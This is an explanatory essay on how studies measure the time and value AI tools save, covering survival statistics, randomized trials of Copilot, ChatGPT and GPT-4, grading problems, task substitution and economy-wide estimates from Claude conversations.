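Medical trials more often report a hazard ratio. For a task, the hazard at a given moment is the rate at which people who are still working finish. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among people still working, those with AI finish at twice the rate of those without it.

But those two groups become less alike as the trial goes on. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) illustrates this with an invented medical trial, adapted here to AI. Suppose half the participants are quick and finish at a rate of 0.25 per hour without AI, while the other half finish at 0.05 per hour. AI doubles both rates for the whole trial. The hazard ratio starts at 2, but quick participants finish and leave the pool sooner if they have AI. By hour eight, they make up about 4% of those still working with AI and 17% of those without it, and the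 hazard ratio has fallen to about 1.4. The benefit of AI seems to be wearing off, although AI is still doubling everyone's rate.

Dumas and Stensrud (2025) argue in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that this selection prevents a hazard ratio from being straightforwardly interpreted as a causal effect. Bartlett and colleagues reply that it does describe a causal effect on the population as a whole, though not on any individual. Both groups consider the probability of an event by a given time easier to interpret, which reduces the practical importance of the dispute.

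Hazard ratios are also easy to misread. If 70% of people finish without AI, a constant hazard ratio of 2 means that 91% finish with it, because the unfinished share falls from 0.3 to 0.3², or 0.09. If AI helps people early on but confuses those who don't finish quickly, the ratio will be above 1 at first and below 1 later, so a single ratio for the whole trial will depend on when the trial stops.

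Another common method is to regress the logarithm of finishing time on whether someone had AI, which gives a percentage change in time. This works well when everyone finishes. If researchers include only finishers, it has the same flaw as the simple average and would show people taking about 25% longer with the helpful tool.

More careful versions of this regression treat the unfinished times as censored. They assume that everyone would eventually finish and that finishing times follow a particular distribution. If 80% of a control arm has not finished by the deadline, most of that distribution falls after the deadline, where the researchers have no data. The model also assigns a very long finishing time to someone who would never finish because they lack the necessary understanding.

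### Comparing people who would finish either way

Sometimes the question really is about speed. An employer may want to know how much time AI saves on work that people would complete anyway, in which case the right people to compare are those who would finish in either arm. Statisticians call this approach principal stratification. It sorts participants into four groups, according to what would happen to them in each arm:

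| | Helpful tool | Harmful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Would finish with or without AI | 20 | 10 |
| Would finish only with AI | 30 | 0 |
| Would finish only without AI | 0 | 10 |
| Would not finish either way | 50 | 80 |

Among people who would finish with or without the tool, the helpful tool saves an hour and the harmful tool saves nothing. Both answers are correct, but we know them only because the trials are invented. In a real trial each person works in one arm, so nobody can observe whether someone who finished would also have finished in the other. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua explain, a randomized trial shows how many people finish in each arm but not how many would finish in both.

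In the trial of the helpful tool, researchers would see 20% of people finish without AI and 50% with it. The share who would finish either way could be from zero to 20%, so the trial can't prove that such people exist.

Researchers usually assume monotonicity, meaning that AI never stops anyone from finishing who would have finished without it. All 20 finishers in the control arm would then have finished with AI too. Because the arms were alike at the start, about 20 of the 50 finishers in the AI arm would also have finished without AI, but nobody knows which 20. AI saved them an hour if they are the fastest 20, who averaged three hours, but slowed them down by three hours if they are the slowest 20, who averaged seven. Even with no random error, the trial can therefore only narrow the effect to between one hour saved and three hours lost.

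Yang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* that many such ranges are too wide to be useful, and propose narrowing them with detailed records of when patients died. An uplift study might use the times at which people reached milestones in a similar way. Monotonicity can also be false, as it is for the harmful tool. The lower completion rate with AI would reveal the violation in that case, but a tool that helped more people finish than it stopped from finishing could violate the assumption without anyone noticing.

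A more basic objection, raised in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, is that the group who would finish either way may be very small or empty, and that identifying the effect within it requires assumptions no experiment can test. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool also can't pick out the staff who belong to this group, so an effect on them alone may not help much with the decision.

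### The GitHub Copilot trial

One of the most influential estimates of the time AI saves comes from comparing only the participants who finished the task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers, randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They measured the time from the creation of a participant's copy of the project until the code first passed all 12 automatic tests.

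The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. That is 55.8% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%), or a time savings factor of about 2.3. But the paper calculates both averages "conditioning on completing the task". Ten of the 45 people with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it didn't finish, so the averages leave out about a quarter of all participants.

According to GitHub's own account of the trial, *Research* (2022), 78% of participants with Copilot finished, compared with 70% of those without it. Peng and colleagues put the difference at 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −11 to +25. Copilot may have helped more people finish, but the trial was too small to tell.

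Differences in who finished probably explain little of the time saving. If Copilot stopped nobody from finishing (monotonicity), the 70% who would finish either way make up about nine-tenths of the Copilot finishers. Even if the remaining tenth had taken no time, the others would have averaged 79 minutes, which is still 51% less than 161 minutes. This calculation treats the observed completion rates as exact. Without monotonicity, the share who would finish either way could be as low as 48%, and selection could then explain more of the time saving.

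The saving is smaller when participants who never finished are counted. If we assume that all the finishers took less than eight hours and count everyone else as eight, the restricted mean survival time (RMST) is about 2.7 hours with Copilot and 4.3 without, or 37% less time.

In the Copilot trial, four people took more than 300 minutes, all of them in the control group. Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them, but dropping them would lower the control average to at most 143 minutes and the saving to at most about 50%. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for finishing after two and a half hours, and people who did not finish received less, so slow participants had little reason to continue. If more of them quit in the control group than in the Copilot group, the average time among control finishers is too low, and the comparison understates how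 much Copilot helped.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that this result, which came from a single short exercise, became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered. It also found that every later study of a broader population showed a smaller effect. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial at Google, found that developers were about 21% faster with AI.

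*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), a study from the design software company Figma, randomly assigned 50 designers and 50 product managers to do three design tasks with or without the company's AI tool. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time. Because this figure excludes people who didn't finish, part of the saving could reflect differences between the groups in who finished.

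## Faster work that is better, worse or wrong

People partly decide for themselves when a task is finished. A consultant can send off a first draft or spend another hour checking the figures, which usually removes some mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. It complicates uplift studies because AI can change both how good the work is after a given time and when people decide to stop.

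Suppose that without AI a report scores 60 after 30 minutes and 80 after an hour. With AI, it scores 80 after 30 minutes and 90 after an hour. Someone who always aims for an 80 will finish in half the time with AI. Someone who always works for an hour will save no time but score 90 instead of 80. The tool is equally good in both cases, but a trial that records only time would show a 50% saving for the first person and none for the second. Even a useless tool can appear to save time if it makes people confident enough to stop after 30 minutes with a 60.

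Researchers can interpret a time saving only if they also measure quality or hold it fixed. The GitHub Copilot trial held it fixed by requiring the code to pass automated tests, although code that passes can still be hard to maintain. Most office work has no such test, so someone has to grade it.

### Writing with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang measured both time and quality in early 2023. They gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. The first task served as a baseline, and half of the participants, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT on the second. Other professionals from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

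The control arm took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT arm took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Quality rose by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations. People did better work in less time, so ChatGPT must have done more than make them stop sooner. The size of the saving still depends on when they chose to stop, because they could have spent the 11 minutes improving the text.

Noy and Zhang tested this by varying the pay. Some participants earned $1 for each grade point, while others earned an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The time saving was similar under both schemes, so the bonus did not lead people to spend the saved minutes on improving their work. A further fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so any difference in their grades reflected what they could do in that time. ChatGPT raised their grades by 0.33 standard deviations, but this group had only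 about 90 people and the result was not statistically significant.

Most people stopped soon after ChatGPT produced a draft. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its output unedited, and those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Editing for longer was not associated with higher grades. Stopping early made sense here because the tasks did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang left out such requirements partly because thorough fact-checking would have exceeded their grading budget, and they expect the need for fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs.

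### Faster and wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In part of the experiment, consultants who used AI worked faster but less accurately. The AI was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on both sides of it.

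About half of the consultants answered 18 questions to develop an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with AI reached the last question 23% to 28% sooner, answered more of the questions, and scored 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.4 for those without it.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 tended to get the answer wrong when someone simply pasted in the material. Some of the consultants with AI also received a short course on writing prompts.

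| Brand recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Correct recommendations per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The hourly rates in the table are calculated from the group averages. A study that measured only time would have reported savings of 18% and 30%. The consultants with prompt training were the fastest and the most often wrong, although the difference in correctness between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation.

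Neither half of the experiment shows how much AI helped consultants overall in 2023, because that depends on how often each kind of task came up in their work.

### Time at equal accuracy

If people with AI are faster and more accurate, the difference in time may understate how much time AI saves, because people without AI would need longer to do equally good work. Bono and Xu, who work for Microsoft, the maker of Security Copilot, tried to estimate how much longer in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024). Their 181 participants, all freelancers, answered questions about failed sign-ins, device policies and devices that didn't comply with company rules.

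Participants with Security Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11 on average and the control arm scored 5.18, so accuracy was 34.53% higher with AI. The reported time saving of 29.79% comes from a calculation with three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the times and scores in the control arm.
2. Use the line to predict how long the control arm would need to reach the AI arm's average score.
3. Compare that prediction with the AI arm's actual average time.

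In an invented example, the control arm averages 50 minutes and 5 points, and each extra point is associated with four extra minutes. The predicted control time for 7 points is therefore 58 minutes. If the AI arm averages 44 minutes and 7 points, the time saving is 24% at equal accuracy, compared with 12% in the raw times.

The line compares different people, so it may not show what the same people would achieve by working longer. High scorers may be slow because they are careful, or fast because they already know the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, control participants who took longer scored lower, so the line predicts that better answers take less time. By this method, Copilot users took 25% longer on these questions. Bono and Xu attribute this largely to the tool's slow responses, and the difference was no longer significant when they left out the first question, on which people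 may still have been learning to use Copilot. The method also assumes that the control arm could have reached the higher score, which may be false for people who lacked the necessary knowledge.

Pay also affected when participants stopped working in this trial. Bono and Xu ranked participants by multiplying their percentile for speed by their percentile for accuracy, and paid the highest-ranked more. Someone at the 90th percentile for speed and the 30th for accuracy scores 0.27, which beats the 0.25 of someone at the 50th percentile for both. Bono and Xu acknowledge that skipping a hard question could increase a participant's pay.

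### Points per minute

Across the four tasks in AISI's workplace trial, AI raised quality by 25% and points per minute, which combines quality and speed, by 61%, but had no statistically significant effect on time. If all three estimates come from the same responses, time must have fallen by about 22% to turn a 25% gain in quality into a 61% gain in points per minute. More than half of the gain in points per minute would then come from a time saving that was not statistically significant.

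The average also hides large differences between tasks. AI improved quality by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task, without significantly changing the time taken. When people had to explain information to others, AI cut the time taken by 42% and doubled the points per minute, but did not significantly change quality. It had no significant effect on the planning task.

Points per minute can also rank bad work above good work. A report that takes 60 minutes and scores 80 earns 1.33 points per minute, while one that takes 15 minutes and scores 30 earns 2.0, which makes it look 50% more productive. If the pass mark is 70, the faster report fails. Someone who kept up that pace for an hour would earn 120 points for four failing reports.

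The consultants' results have the same problem. With GPT-4, they produced slightly more correct recommendations per hour and two to four times as many wrong ones. That would be worthwhile if someone could identify and discard the wrong ones without extra effort, as a programmer sometimes can by running a test. A client who pays for one recommendation can't do that, and would be better off with the slower consultants who worked without GPT-4.

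### The cost of repair

Researchers can measure speed and errors on the same scale by counting the time it takes to fix the errors. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, and the result has a 5% chance of containing an error that takes 120 minutes to fix. The average total is 60 + 0.05 × 120 = 66 minutes. With AI, the task takes 40 minutes but the chance of an error is 25%, so the average total is 40 + 0.25 × 120 = 70 minutes. AI shortens the first draft by a third but lengthens the whole job by 6% on average.

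AI saves time overall only if the increase in the error rate is smaller than the time saved divided by the repair time. In this example that limit is 20/120, or about 17 percentage points, so AI would still save time at an error rate of 20%. For the brand recommendations, consultants with GPT-4 and prompt training saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so by the same rule they saved time overall only if correcting a wrong recommendation takes less than about 47 minutes. A company that had already invested in the wrong brand would lose much more than that.

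This calculation assumes that someone notices the error. If people have to check every piece of work to find the bad ones, the good ones take longer too. Ten minutes of checking would raise the total with AI from 70 minutes to 80. An error that nobody notices, such as wrong laboratory advice that a novice follows, adds no repair time but may do the most damage.

Average quality can rise while severe errors become more common. Suppose 100 reports would all score 70 without AI, but with AI 95 score 78 and five score 18. The average rises to 75, but five clients receive a report that may be worse than none. Small trials can easily miss such cases. If 1% of work done with AI contains a severe error, a trial that examines 50 pieces of work has about a 60% chance of finding no such error.

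Lawyers have particular reason to worry about fast work that is wrong, because a court may punish them for citing a case that an AI invented. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis. Law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

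*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. Each of the 127 students did two tasks without AI and two with each tool (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools improved quality, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. But an earlier version of the paper reported that o1-preview led to some hallucinations (invented facts or cases), while students using Vincent had about as many as students without AI. A law firm might reasonably prefer Vincent even if o1-preview had the higher average score.

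Counting rare errors can take a very large trial. The blogger aleximas describes one in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. To check whether radiologists were missing more cancers, the researchers also counted those that appeared between screenings, and found 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference is small and rests on fewer than 200 cases among more than 100,000 women, so it could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the reduced workload led radiologists to miss more cancers.

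### Work that someone else inherits

Time that an author saves can become extra work for whoever reviews or extends the result. Chen and Stratton, for example, found that code review took longer with AI agents. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* found that after GitHub Copilot launched, open-source projects in programming languages it supported added 17.7% more lines of code. Contributors to those projects also had to resubmit code more often during review, even allowing for the larger number of proposed changes.

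*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI takes other developers longer to extend. In late 2024, developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. The resulting code was then randomly assigned to new developers, who had to extend it without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes with code written with AI and 173 minutes with code written without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI group, so the trial found no evidence that code written with AI takes longer to extend, but could not rule out a considerable slowdown. Automatic scores for code quality were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

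Only 75 of the 225 developers assigned to this second phase submitted a valid solution. If bad code made some people give up, their difficulties would be missing from the times. The first phase can't reliably show how much time AI saved the original developers either. Those with AI took 31% less time, but the researchers had assigned them to use it because they already liked working that way.

The harm looks larger over several months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. The paper's statistical models suggest that these problems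 later slowed development. A one-month trial would have recorded the gain but missed most of the harm.

These findings are compatible with those of Borg and colleagues, who tested one small addition to one application, whereas He and colleagues followed whole projects as problems accumulated. He and colleagues could not randomize, so projects that chose Cursor may have differed from the rest in ways that matching did not remove. They also used proxies for quality, while Borg and colleagues measured how long the next developer took.

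The problem persists with newer tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarizes a study that found about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity in projects using coding agents. Quality declined even in projects whose developers already used AI editors, where agents added little speed.

Large trials provide less evidence about quality. Aleximas describes three randomized trials, covering nearly 5,000 developers, in which an AI tool raised the number of completed code changes by 26%. The share of successful builds, which automatically assemble and check the program, fell by 5.5 percentage points, but Borg and colleagues report that the fall was statistically significant at only one of the three companies and not in the pooled results. Build success is also a crude measure, because code that builds can still do the wrong thing.

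Workers who use AI may also learn less. In a trial that aleximas also summarizes, 52 software engineers used an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. But University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which students who used AI to synthesize legal materials worked faster, did 50% to 70% better, and also did better on a later analysis without AI.

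### Grading the work

All these comparisons depend on grades, which are less reliable than measured times. Blinding graders to who used AI prevents them from favouring one arm on principle, but they may still recognize AI's writing style. Graders also disagree with each other. In Noy and Zhang's trial, different graders' scores for the same text had a correlation of only 0.44. Averaging three graders' scores raises the reliability to about 0.70 by the standard formula. Averaging over hundreds of participants removes most of the effect of random disagreement, but not the effect of a preference that all the graders share.

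Percentage gains in quality also depend on how the work is scored. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people and GPT-4 grade the shoe task. Among consultants with prompt training, AI raised the human grades by 34% but GPT-4's grades by only 19%. The gains in points were nearly the same, at 1.48 and 1.35 out of 10. The percentages differ mainly because GPT-4 graded more generously, giving the control group an average of 7.1 where people gave it 4.4. Footwear design specialists who judged only the creativity of the first answers found a gain of 14%. A 25% gain in one trial can therefore be compared with a 34% gain in another only if the scoring is similar.

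Using a language model as the grader makes large trials affordable, but the grader may be biased towards the style of the AI that helped to write some of the answers. AISI used AI graders with a separate rubric for each task, and had people grade a sample from both arms. It measured agreement between the human and AI grades with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.92 on three tasks and 0.69 on the planning task, the only one where AI had no significant effect, so noisier grading may have hidden a small effect there. High overall agreement does not rule out bias, because a grader that added a few points to every answer written with AI could still rank most answers correctly. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing human and AI grades separately in each arm.

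The most serious grading problem is mistaking polish for correctness. In the brand exercise, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked graders to judge how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them the right answer. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, after adjustment for differences between the consultants. Correct ones written without AI scored about 6. If the researchers had measured quality only by this score, they would have concluded that AI made the consultants faster and better.

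Bono and Xu scored content and clarity separately, so that polished writing would not raise the content score. For each open-ended question, a language model checked which key facts from a list appeared in the answer. Participants with Copilot included 146% more of these facts, so their advantage was not only in the writing. But false statements did not lower the score, so an answer with every key fact and three false statements would still get full marks.

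## From hours saved to value produced

Accurate timing and careful grading don't solve the problem of task substitution, in which people shift effort toward tasks that AI has made faster. When they do, the time saved on their old work can differ widely from the time saved on their new work, and the gain in value can differ from both.

### Three kinds of uplift

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) treat working time as a budget that people spend on tasks, as shoppers spend money on goods. A person has *T* hours. Each task takes *t* hours, and the person does it *x* times. The person picks the mix of tasks that produces the most value, *u*(*x*), where value could mean profit, papers published or anything else the person wants to maximize. AI then cuts the time some tasks take from *t*⁰ to *t*¹, and the best mix changes from *x*⁰ to *x*¹.

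There are now three ways to describe how much AI helped. Σ means adding up over all the tasks.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Σ *t*⁰*x*⁰ / Σ *t*¹*x*⁰ | How many times faster the person could do the pre-AI workload with AI |
| Value uplift | *u*(*x*¹) / *u*(*x*⁰) | How many times more value the person produces in the same hours, when free to choose different tasks |
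| Uplift on new tasks | Σ *t*⁰*x*¹ / Σ *t*¹*x*¹ | How many times longer the present workload would take without AI |

Uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks are both time savings factors, but they apply to different lists of work.

METR illustrates the difference with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for a pull request. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Four of each are worth 4, while seven documents and one pull request are worth only about 2.6. With this formula, the engineer always does best by spending half the day on each kind of work, however long each document or pull request takes.

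Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests in a day split evenly between the two. With AI, the same split produces four documents and eight pull requests, worth √32, or about 5.66, which is 41% more value. The old workload would take six hours with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new workload would take 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%.

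In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Twofold coding speedup | Fivefold coding speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8/6 = +33% | 8/4.8 = +67% |
| Value uplift | √2 = +41% | √5 = +124% |
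| Uplift on new tasks | 12/8 = +50% | 24/8 = +200% |

The choice of measure matters fairly little with the twofold speedup, but with the fivefold one, researchers timing the same engineer could honestly report a gain of either 67% or 200%, depending on the measure.

### Why value uplift lies in between

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that value uplift must fall between the other two measures, given certain assumptions. The twofold example shows why.

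With AI, the engineer could finish the old workload in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything, which would be worth a third more. The engineer would choose a different mix only if it were at least as valuable, so value must rise by at least a third.

For the upper limit, imagine the engineer attempting the new workload before AI existed. It would have taken 12 hours, so eight hours would have been enough for two-thirds of it, worth two-thirds as much. The engineer chose a different mix at the time, which must have been worth at least that. The new value is therefore at most 1.5 times the old. In general:

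uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

Economists have long made the same argument about the cost of living. Measuring the change with last year's shopping basket gives a different result from measuring it with this year's, and the true change is between the two.

The proof assumes that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, which is false if the engineer's team needs only four documents a day. It also assumes that people divide their time in the most valuable way and know how much AI speeds up each task.

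METR warns that the order can reverse when people misjudge how AI affects their speed. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from 60 minutes to 75, but the engineer believes it is faster and moves two hours a day from documents to coding. The engineer now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day. The old workload would take nine hours with AI, an uplift of −11%. The new workload would take 6.8 hours without it, an uplift of −15%, so the uplift on new tasks is the lower of the two. Value falls by 23%, a larger drop than either uplift figure. The developers in METR's first trial also wrongly believed that AI made them faster.

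People may also use AI to learn how it works or because they expect later benefits, rather than to maximize today's output. There is also no standard way to divide a working day into tasks. Cunningham (2026) puts this more bluntly, writing "Tasks are fake" in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*.

A randomized trial can measure either kind of time saving, depending on how people choose the tasks they submit. METR thinks the tasks in its two developer trials were somewhere between old tasks and new ones. As people get used to AI, they will submit more tasks that suit it. The measured saving could then grow from one trial to the next even if the tools stayed the same, unless developers hold back those tasks, as many did in the second trial.

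### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that someone does only because AI has made it quick. If a Cadillac cost as much as a Toyota, many Toyota buyers would buy a Cadillac instead. They would be somewhat better off, but by less than the original price difference, which they had never been willing to pay.

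As an example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months to build. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth months of his time.

Suppose such an app takes two hours to build with AI and 200 without it, a time savings factor of 100. He built it with AI but wouldn't have without it, so the app is worth at least two hours of his time and less than 200, and he gains between zero and 198 hours. To narrow this range, a researcher would need to know the most time he would have spent building it. If that is ten hours, he gains eight. Earlier AI tools had already reduced the time needed and he still didn't start, so his gain is probably far below 198 hours.

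A few minutes of such work can dominate the estimated time savings for a whole day. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by time saved, he now does almost 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day. If he would otherwise have skipped the reviews, his real gain is what they are worth to him, minus the value of five minutes of other work.

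He suggests two ways to measure this. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI. They could also add an artificial delay, such as making people solve CAPTCHAs for five minutes before each task, and see which tasks people stop doing. Tasks that people drop after a small delay can't have been worth much more than the time they took.

### Asking people about speed and value

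Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about speed and value separately. For value, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked what fraction of their work's value they would still have produced without AI.

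The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Treating the speed answer as a gain in output would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, even if the respondents estimated value correctly.

METR had expected an even larger gap. Suppose an academic works a 40-hour week, spending 36 hours as usual and four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long, but the website may add very little to the academic's research.

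There are good reasons to doubt the value answers too. Answers to the questions about months and about the fraction of value should have matched, but did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR also examined the seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed an increase in the amount of output, not in its value.

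METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value uplift of any group. They may have known from METR's first trial how badly people judge AI's effect on their work, or they may have overcorrected. Respondents overall recalled a value uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, around when that trial measured a slowdown in a different group of developers.

### An estimate from Claude conversations

The same problem affects estimates for whole economies. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory made one of the best known in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Their method has four steps:

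1. Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude. For each, it estimated how long a professional would need without AI and how long the user had spent. The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and AI cut the time by about 80%.
2. Claude matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of each occupation.
3. Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task by the share of working time it takes up in its occupation, which Claude also estimated, and by that occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as no faster.
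4. They added up the gains using Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics.

In METR's restatement of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. An 80% time saving makes these tasks five times faster, and 0.11 × ln(5) is about 0.177, which METR gives as roughly 17% more output. Anthropic assumes AI will take ten years to spread through the economy, so this would raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, about doubling its rate since 2019.

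Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast. The exercise leaves out future improvements in AI, which would raise the figure, and the time people spend checking and finishing Claude's work outside the chat, which would lower it. The time estimates are also rough. For 1,000 software jobs, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude had only the title and description of each job. It overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones.

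### Hulten's theorem and large speedups

According to Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one task raises total output by the size of the improvement times the task's share of the total. If a task takes up 10% of working time and becomes 1% more productive, output rises by 0.1%. The calculation can ignore how people rearrange their time in response. The theorem assumes they had already divided it in the best way, so a slight rearrangement gains almost nothing.

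A fivefold speedup is a large change, and the theorem holds only for small ones. Using the logarithm extends it to large changes, but only by assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on the task, like the engineer who always codes for half the day. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. A lower elasticity means people need different kinds of work in more or less fixed proportions, and a higher one means one kind can easily replace another.

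Cunningham calculated how much output rises when AI makes 10% of someone's work five times faster. The answer depends on the elasticity, and on whether researchers measured the 10% before people had AI or afterwards:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | +8.7% | +40% |
| 0.5 | +12% | +26% |
| 1 (constant time shares) | +17.5% | +17.5% |
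| 2 (easy to replace) | +40% | +8.7% |

The same speedup can therefore raise output by less than 9% or by 40%. The two columns move in opposite directions because a time share measured after AI arrived already includes people's response to it. With an elasticity of 2, people who now spend 10% of their time on the task spent only about 2% on it before. Most of the work they now do on the task is work they used to consider not worth the time.

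The Claude estimate uses the time shares of ordinary jobs, so it resembles the "before AI" column. If work is easy to replace, the estimate should be too low. But METR thinks it is probably too high, because people also substitute *within* the tasks that O\*NET lists.

Suppose an office assistant spends ten hours a week preparing documents. After getting Claude, the assistant spends nine of those hours on the usual documents, without AI, and one on summaries that nobody wanted before, which take a fifth as long with Claude. The assistant now finishes 10% fewer of the usual documents and produces some summaries instead. But the calculation treats all ten hours as five times more productive, because the conversations show a fivefold speedup and documents still take up ten hours a week. If enough people do this, even a very large speedup in the observed conversations is compatible with almost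 no gain in value.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues later considered a range of elasticities. But METR points out that they still assume the same speedup for everything within an O\*NET task, so the objection applies to their results too. Answering it would require knowing what share of a worker's translations or memos goes through Claude.

### What eight times as much code is worth

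Kwa avoids some of this uncertainty by starting from how much people produced instead of how fast they worked. In his model, Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code per person implies about 2.83 times as much research output, if researchers used to spend half their time coding. The estimate changes by at most 3% for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. The amount of code is informative because people who can code quickly will write much more code only if they have a use for it.

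This stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the actual factor of eight. The increase also rules out fixed proportions between code and other research. If each experiment needed a set amount of code, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, even if writing it took no time.

These estimates treat every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes are expensive, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's result to between 2.3 and 2.7. Also applying Kwa's adjustment for wordier code lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the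 code.

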